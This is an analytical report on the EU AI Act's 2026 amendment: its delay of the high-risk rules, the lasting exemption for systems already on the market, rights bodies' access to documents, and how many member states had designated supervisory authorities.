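The data protection authorities and the rights networks opposed the Commission's plan to drop the registration duty for Annex III systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk. A company might argue, for instance, that its recruitment software only puts applications into a standard format. Under the plan, the company would only have had to keep a written record of that assessment.

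The EDPB and EDPS argued that providers should have to register systems they consider exempt, because a record in the provider's own files was not enough. Registration lets the public see why the provider thinks a system is exempt, lets an employer check that reasoning before buying the product, and alerts authorities to systems they may want to examine. Without it, providers might claim the exemption too easily or, in the words of the EDPB and EDPS (2026) press release, "to avoid public scrutiny".

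The two bodies supported their case with an estimate from the Commission, which had proposed the change. The Commission expected the change to benefit at most 1,485 companies and save each of them €100 a year, or up to €148,500 in total.

Equinet and ENNHRI added that, without registration, affected people and rights bodies would find it almost impossible to check whether providers were using the exemption lawfully. They pointed out that EU law already requires stricter registration for medical devices and electrical equipment. They also saw the database as a way to check whether deployers had carried out the fundamental rights assessments the Act requires.

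The legislators kept the registration duty in a shorter form. This is one of the clearest cases of the two groups getting a change they asked for, although the outcome alone does not show that their advice caused it.

They had less influence on relief for smaller companies. The Commission proposed extending some of the Act's concessions for small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps. Both groups objected that a company's size is a poor indicator of the harm its AI can do, because a small provider can sell a hiring tool to employers who use it on thousands of applicants. The legislators nevertheless accepted the extension.

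### Access to companies' documents

Article 77 of the 2024 Act let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, ask providers and deployers directly for the documents they must keep under the Act. The Commission also proposed that these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority instead.

Equinet and ENNHRI wanted rights bodies to keep direct access to information. They feared that market surveillance authorities would delay requests or filter the information, and that rights bodies would come to depend on another authority's capacity and willingness to act. The market surveillance authorities would also have more work. The networks saw a possible conflict with the EU directive on standards for equality bodies, which requires that these bodies have effective access to the information they need to establish discrimination.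 United Nations standards for human rights institutions contain a similar requirement.

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wrote to Ireland's department of enterprise about the same issue. It warned that the change could cause "avoidable friction, delay, and potential refusals" while a body was still gathering information. IHREC had discussed the matter with both European networks, so its letter is not fully independent support for their view.

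The EDPB and EDPS were more willing to accept an intermediary. They welcomed a central contact point because it would reduce the burden on companies, but noted that it could make the procedure less efficient if it became the only route. They therefore asked for several safeguards:

- The market surveillance authority should only pass requests on, without judging whether they are necessary or proportionate.
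- It should supply the information without undue delay, including in cross-border cases.
- The change should not affect data protection authorities' independence or their existing powers to obtain information under privacy law.

They also welcomed a new duty on rights bodies and market surveillance authorities to help each other. Equinet and ENNHRI approved of cooperation in principle but worried that a binding duty would strain their members' resources and independence. They preferred that cooperation be mentioned in a recital, part of a law's non-binding introduction.

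After the Parliament and the Council had adopted their negotiating positions, civil society organisations wrote in an open letter of April 2026 that these positions "seriously weakened" the oversight powers of rights bodies. The letter appeared on the website of EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups.

The adopted law kept the intermediary but let rights bodies keep any direct access they have under other laws. Data protection authorities therefore keep their broad powers to demand information under privacy law. The provision also reduces the conflict with the equality directive, but how much an equality body can obtain directly depends on national law.

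The new route also makes rights bodies more dependent on the readiness of market surveillance authorities. For example, an equality body might receive a complaint about a hiring tool in a country whose authority has no staff or legal powers. Under the 2024 text, the equality body could have asked the provider for the technical documentation itself. Now its request under the AI Act may stall, even if the equality body is ready to investigate.

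The EDPB and EDPS saw a similar risk in the AI Office's exclusive role. They doubted that a general duty to cooperate would let national authorities start a case if the Office had not acted or did not want to act. The adopted law only partly addressed this concern, by requiring the Office to answer national authorities' requests.

### Agreements, differences and interests

The AP, the data protection bodies and the two rights networks all feared that postponement would weaken protection of fundamental rights. They also opposed weakening organisations' duty to ensure their staff understand AI. Fuchs, Müller and the AP were concerned that companies needed clear rules and an authority to turn to.

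The supervisors and rights bodies disagreed about how to respond to the lack of preparation. Müller thought extra time could be useful, and the EDPB and the EDPS found some of the reasons for a delay understandable. The AP wanted governments and companies to speed up their preparations whether or not the legislators postponed the rules. Equinet and ENNHRI said that unfinished institutions did not justify any postponement of companies' duties.

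Each body also had something to gain. The AP wanted money and a Dutch law that would give it powers, while Hamburg and the other German state authorities were defending a role the federal government planned to give to the Bundesnetzagentur. The EDPB and the EDPS asked for an advisory role for the EDPB in EU-level test environments and an observer's seat on the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. Equinet and ENNHRI were protecting their members' direct access to documents. These interests are a reason for caution about the bodies' predictions, but they matter less for claims that others can check, such as the claim that dropping registration would save little.

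The AP, the Hamburg commissioner and the Bundesnetzagentur all lacked market surveillance powers under the AI Act when they made their statements. They could describe the state of preparations but had no experience of enforcing the high-risk rules.

| Body | Legal role at the time | Date | View of the delay | View of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI (Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg) | Data protection authority; expected to supervise some high-risk AI | 31 July 2025 | None, as the Commission had not yet proposed it | Germany was late, leaving companies and public bodies without an official contact |
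| Bundesnetzagentur (Klaus Müller) | Intended market surveillance authority, without powers under the Act | January 2026 | Could help with standards and implementation, but clarity was crucial | No separate assessment reported |
| EDPB and EDPS | Advisers on the proposal; the EDPS also oversees AI in EU institutions | 20 January 2026 | Reasons partly valid, but a risk to fundamental rights; keep some dates and minimise the delay | Repeated the Commission's point that authorities and standards were late |
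| AP (Netherlands) | Data protection authority and coordinator of algorithm supervision; intended market surveillance authority | February 2026, announced 16 March | Undesirable | Insufficient progress on powers and standards |
| Equinet and ENNHRI | Networks of equality and human rights bodies, including bodies with access to documents under Article 77 | 12 March 2026 | Opposed; rules should preferably apply from August 2026 | Late authorities may affect enforcement but do not justify a delay |

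## What the delay does to supervisors' powers

The supervisors and rights bodies warned that the delay would weaken people's protection against high-risk AI. The 2026 amendment left the market surveillance authorities' powers largely in place, and most of these have applied since 2 August 2026. But it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set companies' duties for them, so the authorities have much less to enforce.

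### Why no system counts as high-risk yet

On 15 December 2025, Commission officials explained to the member states what postponing the high-risk chapter would do to the rest of the Act. Their slides, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), contain this reasoning:

1. Article 6 of the Act defines which systems are high-risk, and it belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III.
2. While Section 1 does not apply, Article 6 does not apply either, so no system counts as high-risk.
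3. Some duties elsewhere in the Act may already apply, but they have no practical effect, because no company or public body is yet subject to them.

The officials' example was Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. An applicant rejected by a CV sorter in autumn 2026 cannot use this right, because the sorter does not yet count as high-risk.

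The slides described the Commission's original proposal and do not bind any court, but their reasoning still holds. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the legislators postponed the same three sections of Chapter III, except for one paragraph on the Commission's guidelines for classifying systems.

Several other provisions have no effect yet for the same reason. Providers of a CV sorter do not yet have to enter it in the EU database or report serious incidents involving it. The shortened registration duty for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk will also have no effect before December 2027.

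The Commission had named Article 80 and the right to complain as safeguards against providers who wrongly claim that their systems are not high-risk. Article 80 lets an authority re-examine such a claim and fine a provider that misclassified its system to evade the rules. Providers do not yet have to classify their systems, so for now authorities can't overrule their classifications. Anyone can complain about a biased CV sorter, but the bias alone does not breach any rule of the Act that currently applies.

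The position of equality bodies and other rights bodies is similar. The European Parliament and Council of the EU dropped the words that had limited Article 77, on access to documents, to high-risk systems in Annex III. Formally, rights bodies can therefore already ask for documents about any AI system. But Article 77 covers only documents that exist because of the AI Act. The duty to write technical documentation has been postponed, so an equality body that asks for a CV sorter's bias tests may find that the provider did not have to run any.

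### Systems already on the market

Many Annex III systems will not have to meet the requirements even after 2 December 2027, because Article 111 exempts those already on the market or in use by then unless their design later changes significantly. The Act's bans still apply to these systems.

The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. An employer that uses an exempt CV sorter therefore has no duty under the Act to assign human oversight, keep logs or tell applicants about the tool. Read literally, the wording exempts operators of these systems from everything in the Act, including the transparency duties, except the bans. The legislators probably did not intend to go that far, because the same article gives providers of older generative systems a deadline for marking AI-generated content.

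#### The new cut-off date

The amendment replaced the cut-off of 2 August 2026 with "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". This wording is imprecise because parts of Chapter III already apply. Recital 39 of the amendment refers to the date when the "relevant provisions" start, which suggests that the new cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

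For Annex I systems, the cut-off for the exemption therefore moved by two years, although their start date moved by only one. A high-risk medical device that first goes on sale in early 2027 now qualifies for the exemption. Under the 2024 Act it would have missed out, even though the rules for such products were not due to start until August 2027.

#### Further copies and later changes

The rule that a provider can keep selling copies of an exempt system comes from recital 39, not from Article 111 itself. A private employer that buys its first licence in 2030 can therefore get an exempt tool if another customer bought the same one in 2027.

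*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, explains that a recital does not bind on its own, but authorities and courts use it to interpret the articles. A court could still decide that Article 111 protects only the individual units sold before the cut-off. That seems unlikely, since the recital addresses the point directly and nothing in the article contradicts it.

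The recital is less consistent about later design changes. One sentence lets sales continue as long as the design "remains unchanged", but another requires full compliance only after a significant change. The article itself refers to significant changes, so a small bug fix should not end the exemption.

Larger updates are harder to judge. The recitals of the 2024 Act treat a significant change as essentially the same as a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system never had a conformity assessment, so the definition does not fit it well. A provider that retrains its CV sorter on new data every year could argue that the design is unchanged, and an authority could disagree.

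#### Systems for public authorities

The separate compliance deadline of 2 August 2030 covers only older high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities". The meaning of "intended" could be disputed when a provider markets a tool to employers in general and a municipality buys it. The provider might say it designed the tool for companies, and a supervisor could reply that a provider that knowingly sells to municipalities intends them to use it.

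### One hiring tool under both versions of the law

Suppose a company first sells a CV-screening tool on 1 September 2026. The tool ranks applicants and clearly falls under Annex III, and its design does not change significantly later. The company built it on another firm's model, so the national authority supervises it rather than the AI Office doing so. Assume also that this authority has the staff and legal powers it needs.

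Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk rules would have started a month before the sale. The authority could have demanded the provider's technical documentation from the first day. The marked-up version of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows what this has to contain, including:

- the risks of discrimination;
- the human oversight that the tool needs;
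- the reasons why the provider's performance measures suit this tool;
- the risk management system;
- relevant changes over the tool's lifetime;
- the standards that the provider followed or, if it followed none, a detailed description of how it met the requirements.

The last item means that an authority could have checked the tool even without harmonised standards, but it would have had to judge the provider's own solutions. The provider would also have had to sign a declaration that the tool complied with EU data protection law.

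The authority could have asked a private employer for the tool's logs and for evidence that competent staff oversaw it. A public employer would also have had to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and publish a summary of the findings in the EU database.

Under the amended law, the authority cannot demand any of this in September 2026. It can ask for information to check whether the tool breaks a ban or a transparency duty, but the provider does not need a file on accuracy or bias. When the high-risk rules start in December 2027, nothing changes for the private employer, because the tool was already on the market. The public employer and the provider must comply by 2 August 2030 if the tool was intended for public authorities.

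If the company instead waits until 1 February 2028 to sell the same tool, the high-risk rules apply from that day under both versions of the law. The remaining differences are small. For example, the amended law lets a small mid-cap provider write simpler documentation.

| First sale | Employer | What a supervisor could demand under the 2024 Act | What a supervisor can demand under the amended Act |
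|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Private | Provider's technical documentation; employer's logs and evidence of human oversight | Only what is needed to check the bans and general duties; no high-risk file unless the design changes significantly from 2 December 2027 |
| 1 September 2026 | Public | The same as for a private employer, plus the fundamental rights assessment and database entry | The same as for a private employer until 2 August 2030, then everything the 2024 Act required |
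| 1 February 2028 | Private | Provider's technical documentation; employer's logs and evidence of human oversight | The same as under the 2024 Act |
| 1 February 2028 | Public | The same as for a private employer, plus the fundamental rights assessment and database entry | The same as under the 2024 Act |

The legislators postponed the start date by 16 months, but a public employer can use the September 2026 tool for 47 months before the high-risk rules apply to it. A private employer may never have to follow them. In 2029, two companies could use equally risky tools to reject applicants, and a supervisor could demand the technical documentation only for the tool that went on sale a few months after the other.

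### What supervisors can still use under the AI Act

The bans apply to every system, whenever it was sold. For instance, an authority can act against a video interview tool that infers applicants' emotions, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images without consent were added on 2 December 2026. But a CV sorter does not break any ban merely by ranking people on irrelevant or biased criteria.

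The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content. A company that uses a recruitment chatbot has to tell applicants that it is AI, but the duties do not cover a CV sorter that never communicates with applicants.

The Act also still requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but legislators weakened this duty so that it does not require any particular level of knowledge. A supervisor can use it to ask an employer how it trained its recruiters to use a ranking tool, but not to act against an unfair ranking if the training was adequate.

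#### The procedure for AI systems that present a risk

Article 79 looks like the best way to close the gap, because it covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, not only high-risk ones. *Article 79* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the article's start date as 2 August 2026, which the amendment did not postpone.

An authority that has sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, generally within 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states.

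An authority can start the procedure because of a risk, but it must find a breach of the Act before it can order anything. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 79* gives the same sequence. For example, the authority might open an evaluation because a CV sorter appears to reject older applicants unfairly. If the tool breaks no ban or transparency duty, the authority will find that it complies with the rules in force, however unfair its results are.

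A recital of the 2024 Act, reproduced on the legal website Springlex, supports this narrow reading. It limits the procedure to high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that present a risk and breach the transparency requirements. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, but only if the system is high-risk, and no system has that status yet.

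An authority might instead try Article 19 of the EU's general law on product surveillance, which requires products that present a serious risk to be withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the risk. It is unclear whether this covers software whose only fault is treating some job applicants unfairly.

Article 79 still has some use before December 2027. Companies must cooperate with the evaluation, and if the authority finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the relevant rights bodies. The findings about the CV sorter could therefore help an equality body or data protection authority start a case under the law it enforces.

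### What other laws cover

#### Data protection law

Data protection law is the broadest alternative to the delayed rules for supervising a CV sorter, because the tool processes personal data about every applicant. The amended Act leaves data protection authorities' powers intact, so they can still demand information from an employer, order it to stop unlawful processing and fine it. The AP's investigation of the Dutch tax authority shows that these authorities can examine algorithmic selection without using the AI Act.

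But these rules mostly bind the organisation that decides how to use the data, which here is the employer. They do not require the software company to prove that its tool is accurate before selling it. The rule against fully automated decisions may not apply if a recruiter makes the final choice, depending on how much the recruiter relies on the ranking. A data protection authority may have to investigate many employers separately to deal with one flaw in a product they all use.

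The amendment's new Article 4a makes it easier for companies to look for bias by letting providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct it under strict conditions. The legislators wanted providers of high-risk systems to be able to use this permission while preparing for the rules. But Article 4a doesn't require anyone to test for bias, and the duty that would require it for a CV sorter begins only in December 2027, so testing is optional for its provider until then.

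#### Equality law

Equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program causes it. The Dutch ruling against Meta over job advertisements shows that this prohibition can be applied to an algorithm. In some ways equality law reaches further than the AI Act, because it concerns the outcome for applicants and applies regardless of when a tool went on sale or whether it is high-risk.

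Equality law depends on someone discovering the discrimination. An applicant sees one rejection and usually cannot compare it with other applicants' results. The postponed rules would have helped by requiring employers to tell applicants about the tool and providers to document the risks of bias. Equality law is also little help if a tool's errors are unrelated to sex, ethnic origin or another protected characteristic. A CV sorter that ranks people lower because of the file format they used may be unfair to thousands of applicants without discriminating in the legal sense.

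#### Product safety law

The gap is smaller for Annex I systems because existing product law still covers them. A medical device that contains AI must still meet the EU's medical device rules, which include an outside assessment for riskier devices. The authorities responsible for these products can also order a dangerous one off the market.

These laws may not cover every risk from AI. Recital 37 of the amendment lists bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks that the AI Act addresses in addition to product law. A device maker may have to show that a scanner is safe and works as intended, but not have to examine its AI as the Act would require.

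*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, on the example of a chatbot in a doll that could tell a child to do something harmful. Caroli argued that nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until legislators updated the toy safety law. She was warning about proposals to leave AI in products to sectoral laws, not about the delay alone. She probably overstated the problem, because general product safety and liability rules also exist. But her example shows why a rule written for toys' physical and chemical dangers may be a poor fit for what a toy says.

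Product safety law does not help with the CV sorter, because the harm the sorter causes is the loss of a fair chance at a job.

### The dispute over a lasting exemption

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption for older systems "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in an April 2026 interview with Soares. Caroli said a hiring tool sold before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that a large part of the high-risk systems sold before that date would never have to comply.

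Lagodinsky and Vranken also feared that providers would rush systems to market before the rules start. A provider that does so can avoid compliance costs, and it saves the most on systems with the most obligations. The Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing (2026), a Dutch parliamentary committee that advises on fundamental rights, saw the same possible incentive and suggested that members of parliament ask why the wider exemption was necessary.

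The legislators justify the exemption in recital 39 as giving providers "sufficient time" and clarifying the rules for existing systems. There is a reasonable case for protecting a company that designed a product before the requirements applied, because rebuilding a finished tool can cost more than designing it to meet them from the start, and customers who already rely on it would have to wait or switch to another.

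But a need for time does not explain a permanent exemption, because the legislators could have given providers more time without one. They could have kept the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 and given systems sold after it until December 2027 to comply. The 2024 Act already set separate cut-off and compliance dates for Annex I systems. The legislators could also have set a final deadline for systems used by private companies, as they did for those meant for public authorities.

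Another reply is that the exemption existed before the delay and that software rarely stays the same for long. A provider that never significantly improves its CV sorter may lose customers to competitors, but a major redesign will bring the tool under the Act. The exemption could therefore be much less valuable than Vranken expected, particularly for products built on fast-changing AI models.

It also gives providers a reason to describe large changes as small ones. A supervisor would have trouble proving otherwise, because the provider is exempt from the duty to document changes over a system's lifetime. The supervisor might have to reconstruct an old version of the system to show that the new one differs significantly.

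The critics are right that the delay enlarged an exemption that can last indefinitely. Their case about its scale is weaker, because they spoke before the law was final and none of them offered figures on how many systems would qualify or evidence that providers had brought launches forward. The size of the problem will depend mostly on how often providers redesign their systems and how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

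### How far "uncontrolled" is accurate

Other laws still apply to high-risk AI during the delay, so the claim that its risks go uncontrolled is wrong if taken literally. An employer that discriminates with a CV sorter is breaking the law in 2026, and a data protection authority can stop it from using applicants' data unlawfully. The claim is weakest for products such as medical devices, which must still pass the safety checks that applied before the AI Act.

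It is much closer to the truth for Annex III systems that the bans do not cover. No authority can yet use the AI Act to make the provider of a CV sorter or a credit scoring tool show that it tested the product for bias and accuracy. Other laws apply mainly to the organisations that use these tools, and often only after someone has noticed the harm. This is a serious gap in oversight for people who cannot see how software judged them, and it will remain for some privately used systems after December 2027.

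The high-risk rules had never applied, so the delay postponed a protection that was due to start in August 2026 rather than removing an existing one. How much supervision people lost in practice therefore also depends on whether the national authorities could have enforced those rules on time.

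## How many member states had authorities in place

Most member states had not finished designating their AI Act authorities by 17 June 2026, about six weeks before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems were originally due to start. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and tracks these designations, counted nine of the 27 countries that had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by that date. Another 12 had announced plans, drafted a law or appointed only one of the two. Six had appointed neither.

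A figure of eight out of 27, from March 2026, seems to confirm this, but it counts something else and is easy to misread.

### What "eight of 27" counts

The figure comes from Marcelin, who counted the single points of contact on the European Commission's public list. In April 2026 the list still showed a contact for only eight countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission marked those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as provisional because the national decisions still awaited final adoption. The other 19 countries had only a dash.

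A dash means the Commission had not published a contact for that country, though the country may still have had an authority. Article 70 of the Act, reproduced on the website of the German consultancy DATUREX, requires governments to tell the Commission about all their notifying and market surveillance authorities, but the Commission only has to publish the single points of contact.

Machine Herald (2026), a website with machine-written articles, read the list as identifying "only five member states with fully designated authorities". The list cannot support that claim because it leaves out notifying authorities. In April it also had no entry for Finland, whose law designating both types of authority had been in force since January.

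The eight countries with a contact were not necessarily ready to enforce the rules, because a contact may have no staff and no power to fine. In September 2025, the Irish government described Ireland as one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules because it had designated some 15 authorities (Euronews, 2025). However, Ireland had not yet set up the national AI office that was meant to coordinate them.

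### Stages of readiness

| Stage | What has happened | What the counts show |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The government has announced an authority or drafted a law | Most of the 12 countries in the tracker's middle group in June 2026 |
| Designated | A binding national decision names the authorities | Nine countries had designated both types in June 2026 |
| Notified | The government has told the Commission who the authorities are | Eight countries had a published contact in March 2026, three of them provisional |
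| Able to fine | National law sets penalties and says who can impose them | Nothing |
| Staffed | The authority has money and people with the right skills | Nothing |

Countries do not always go through these stages in order. Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that Cyprus was one of the first to notify the Commission, although it had not published an implementing law. Spain set up its AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act existed, but the Commission still listed its designation as provisional in April 2026.

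The counts cover only an authority's legal mandate, not its staffing or its power to impose fines. Notification mainly lets the AI Office and other countries know whom to contact.

### The counts from August 2025 to December 2026

According to Pinto's figures, only Denmark and Lithuania had completed laws designating their authorities by 23 July 2025, ten days before the deadline. Twenty-one countries had not yet sent a bill to parliament, and 13 had not even announced which authorities they would choose.

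Pinto gave three reasons for the delays. Some governments struggled to divide the powers among existing bodies, as in France. Some parliaments were slow, such as Luxembourg's, which had been considering a bill for months. Politics also delayed the work, for example in Germany, which held an early election.

Euronews reported that by September 2025 the Commission had disclosed which countries had a contact but had not disclosed the full list of authorities. The count of eight came in March 2026, and the tracker's count of nine came in June.

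Later sources are less exact. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped the authorities in the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries on 1 September. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, a commentary for businesses, reported that the Commission had updated its list of authorities on 7 September. Several countries still had no authority on the list and more were awaiting final approval, but Brinsa gave no totals.

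| Date | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Pinto | Countries with a completed law designating authorities | 2 of 27 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | Single points of contact on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| April 2026 | European Commission | The same list, by status | 5 final, 3 provisional, 19 missing |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Countries that had designated both types of authority | 9 of 27, with 12 partial and 6 unclear |
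| 1 September 2026 | Cabas Arráiz | Individual market surveillance authorities in 30 countries | 41 |
| 7 September 2026 | Brinsa | Countries on the Commission's list | Several missing and more provisional; no total |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. The July 2025 and June 2026 figures are the most comparable, and they suggest that the number of countries with legally designated authorities rose from two to about nine in eleven months. The comparison is still inexact. For example, the tracker includes Cyprus, which Pinto did not count because it had no published law.

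The June tracker is the latest of these sources to show, for every country, whether authorities had been legally designated or only planned. Germany's implementing law took effect at the end of July, which probably raised the total to ten. Other countries may have followed by December.

The totals also count Malta and Germany equally, although one large country's law can affect more people than the laws of several small countries. The nine countries in the June count have about a fifth of the EU's population, and most of those people live in Italy. Germany, France, Spain and Poland were all in the middle group. Including Germany raises the share to about two-fifths.

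### Why the sources disagree

Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia were both on the Commission's list in April and in the tracker's top group in June. The two sources differed on seven other countries:

- **Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta** had designated both types of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the Commission listed no contact for them.
- **Luxembourg and Spain** had provisional contacts on the Commission's list. The tracker put them in the middle group because Luxembourg's law was still a draft and Spain had only proposed a notifying authority.
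- **Latvia** had a final entry on the Commission's list, but the tracker mentions only a ministry report that recommended authorities.

The counts differ partly because the tracker's top group requires two types of authority, while the Commission's list requires only a contact. Delay also contributed. Slovenia's law came into force in November 2025, yet the Commission still marked its contact as provisional in April 2026. Cabas Arráiz also found authorities in national law that did not appear on the Commission's websites, and attributed this to administrative lag.

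Latvia is harder to explain. Either the tracker missed a decision or the Commission published a contact before Latvia had completed its arrangements.

Sources disagree about Denmark, even though it has a law in force. The tracker lists a Danish law that designated three market surveillance authorities from 2 August 2025. But a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated national supervision and had no route for complaints. The sources may disagree because the earlier law did not cover all the rules that began to apply in August 2026. If so, a country can count as "clear" even though no authority there can enforce some of the Act's rules.

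Cabas Arráiz's mapping gives the most favourable picture, with only two of the 30 countries, Bulgaria and Iceland, classed as lacking a defined system of supervision. But it lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia as having a central supervisor, although according to the tracker in June, none of them had appointed an authority. The mapping therefore seems to include expected arrangements as well as legal ones. Of its 72 entries, 60 (about 83%) rest on primary sources such as laws and decrees.

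### Few notifying authorities, many market surveillance authorities

Pinto also studied how countries planned to divide the work. From February to July 2025, Pinto collected laws, drafts and announcements from government and parliamentary websites, the press and legal blogs, often using machine translation. Pinto found plans for 14 countries. Two lacked official backing, because a small party had proposed the Bulgarian plan and the German one was a draft from before the election. The study could not cover confidential talks between ministries, so some governments may have been further along than they appeared.

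Nine of the 14 countries planned a single notifying authority, and none planned more than four. Market surveillance was spread across many more authorities, with seven countries planning three or fewer and the other seven planning between five and 13. The plans included 26 notifying authorities and 70 market surveillance authorities in total. France, which was not among the 14, later announced a scheme with 17 market surveillance authorities, some of which would share responsibility for the same kind of system.

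This pattern arises because a notifying authority does one specialised job, approving and monitoring certifiers, while market surveillance covers banks, hospitals, schools and police forces. A financial supervisor already knows how banks decide on loans, which helps it check a credit scoring tool. But it may know little about machine learning, and the more authorities a country has, the more of them need to hire people with that expertise.

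Countries also gave data protection authorities different roles. The EDPB recommended in July 2024 that governments make them the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI and the single points of contact. Nine of the 14 countries gave them a market surveillance role, but only Luxembourg made its authority the single point of contact. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland gave them neither role. The EDPS (2026) told the Parliament's AI Act working group in March that many early commentators had seen its own role, supervising AI in the EU institutions, as a model for the member states. Most governments chose differently, largely because the Act covers a whole market and not only public bodies.

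Most countries relied on existing bodies. Five gave work to authorities that were new or had not been supervisors before. Two of these countries, Poland and Spain, chose bodies dedicated to AI. Pinto expected existing authorities to benefit from their experience and new ones to lose time organising themselves, although a new body can design its work around AI from the start.

### How a law firm arrived at 2,000 authorities

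The law firm CMS gives a much larger number. Its *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* argues that all member states met their duty to notify the Commission and that the resulting list has about 2,000 names. This contradicts the Commission's own list of contacts, which was missing most countries months later.

CMS counted far more authorities than Pinto largely because it included those that already enforce EU product law, using the Commission's lists for 38 categories of product. The Act gives such authorities a role when a product under an Annex I law contains high-risk AI. The authority that checks lifts, for example, can also be responsible for the AI that controls a lift's safety functions. Pinto left these authorities out unless a national AI law or draft named them.

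CMS's total is too high as a measure of AI supervision. Its 38 categories include crystal glass, textile labels and tobacco, which are not in Annex I. The total also counts regional offices, such as an economic inspectorate in Madeira, that may never deal with a high-risk AI system. It is useful as a warning about how many bodies might one day have to interpret the Act, but it does not show that 2,000 offices had AI specialists, or that any of them could supervise an AI system that sorts CVs.

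Cabas Arráiz's figure of 41 market surveillance authorities, by contrast, is too low. Ireland's 15 and France's planned 17 would leave only nine for the other 28 countries, so the mapping clearly leaves out many sectoral supervisors.

CMS separately counted 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights and have powers under Article 77, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. By June 2026 all 27 countries had named such bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute. But these bodies must now request documents under the Act through market surveillance authorities, which many countries had not yet designated.

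### Staff and money

Article 70 of the Act requires member states to designate authorities and give them "adequate technical, financial and human resources". The authorities must have enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks, among other subjects. The Act does not specify how many staff are enough.

Governments must also report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and assess whether these are adequate. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for designating the authorities. These reports would show more about readiness than a list of designated authorities, but a government that had not chosen its authorities would have found it hard to assess their staffing.

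Late designation also delays recruitment. Pinto pointed out that an authority may need to reorganise its teams and priorities before it can take on the new work. Reorganising is difficult while ministries are still arguing over which authority to designate.

The best-known staffing estimate for the EU as a whole covers only the systems whose supervision the Commission wanted to move to the AI Office. In December 2025 the Commission told governments that member states would need 117 full-time posts in total to supervise these systems if the work stayed national, according to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The Commission would need 53 extra posts for the same work, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

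The national figure averages just over four posts per country. It excludes all the systems that stay with national authorities, so the total number of staff they need must be higher, but that total cannot be calculated from the estimate.

The figure of 117 posts is also an estimate of how many are needed, not a count of people in place. The comparison helped the Commission's case, since it was arguing for more central supervision. Its general point is still plausible, because one office can examine a widely used system once, while 27 countries might each have to hire someone who can examine it.

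The AI Office had staffing problems too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation, which found that tight budgets and a lack of staff had hampered enforcement of the Act. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. Because the unit is only one part of the Office, its size is weak evidence about the supervision of hiring or credit tools, but it suggests that moving work to Brussels will not by itself solve the shortage.

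### Coordination across sectors and borders

When several authorities share the work, they have to agree on who handles each case. A complaint about a hiring tool, for example, might concern data protection, working conditions and the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* explains that authorities in other member states can also turn to the single point of contact.

Governments discussed these problems at an event on the Act's implementation in March 2026. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026), they were struggling to ensure smooth cooperation between sectors and countries and had no easy solution. One country might assign enforcement to its telecoms regulator, another to its data protection authority and a third to its cybersecurity agency. Stavros Tsiakkouris, an official in Cyprus's digital ministry, said, "The institutional structures vary in each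 country, and we need to respect them."

This variety makes it harder to treat the same product consistently across countries. EU privacy law has a "one-stop shop", in which one data protection authority takes the lead on a cross-border case. Marcelin contrasts this with the AI Act, which mostly leaves AI systems to national authorities. A provider that sells a CV sorter in ten countries might therefore face ten authorities with different views. But a country with a working authority can act against the tool on its own market even if the provider's home country has none.

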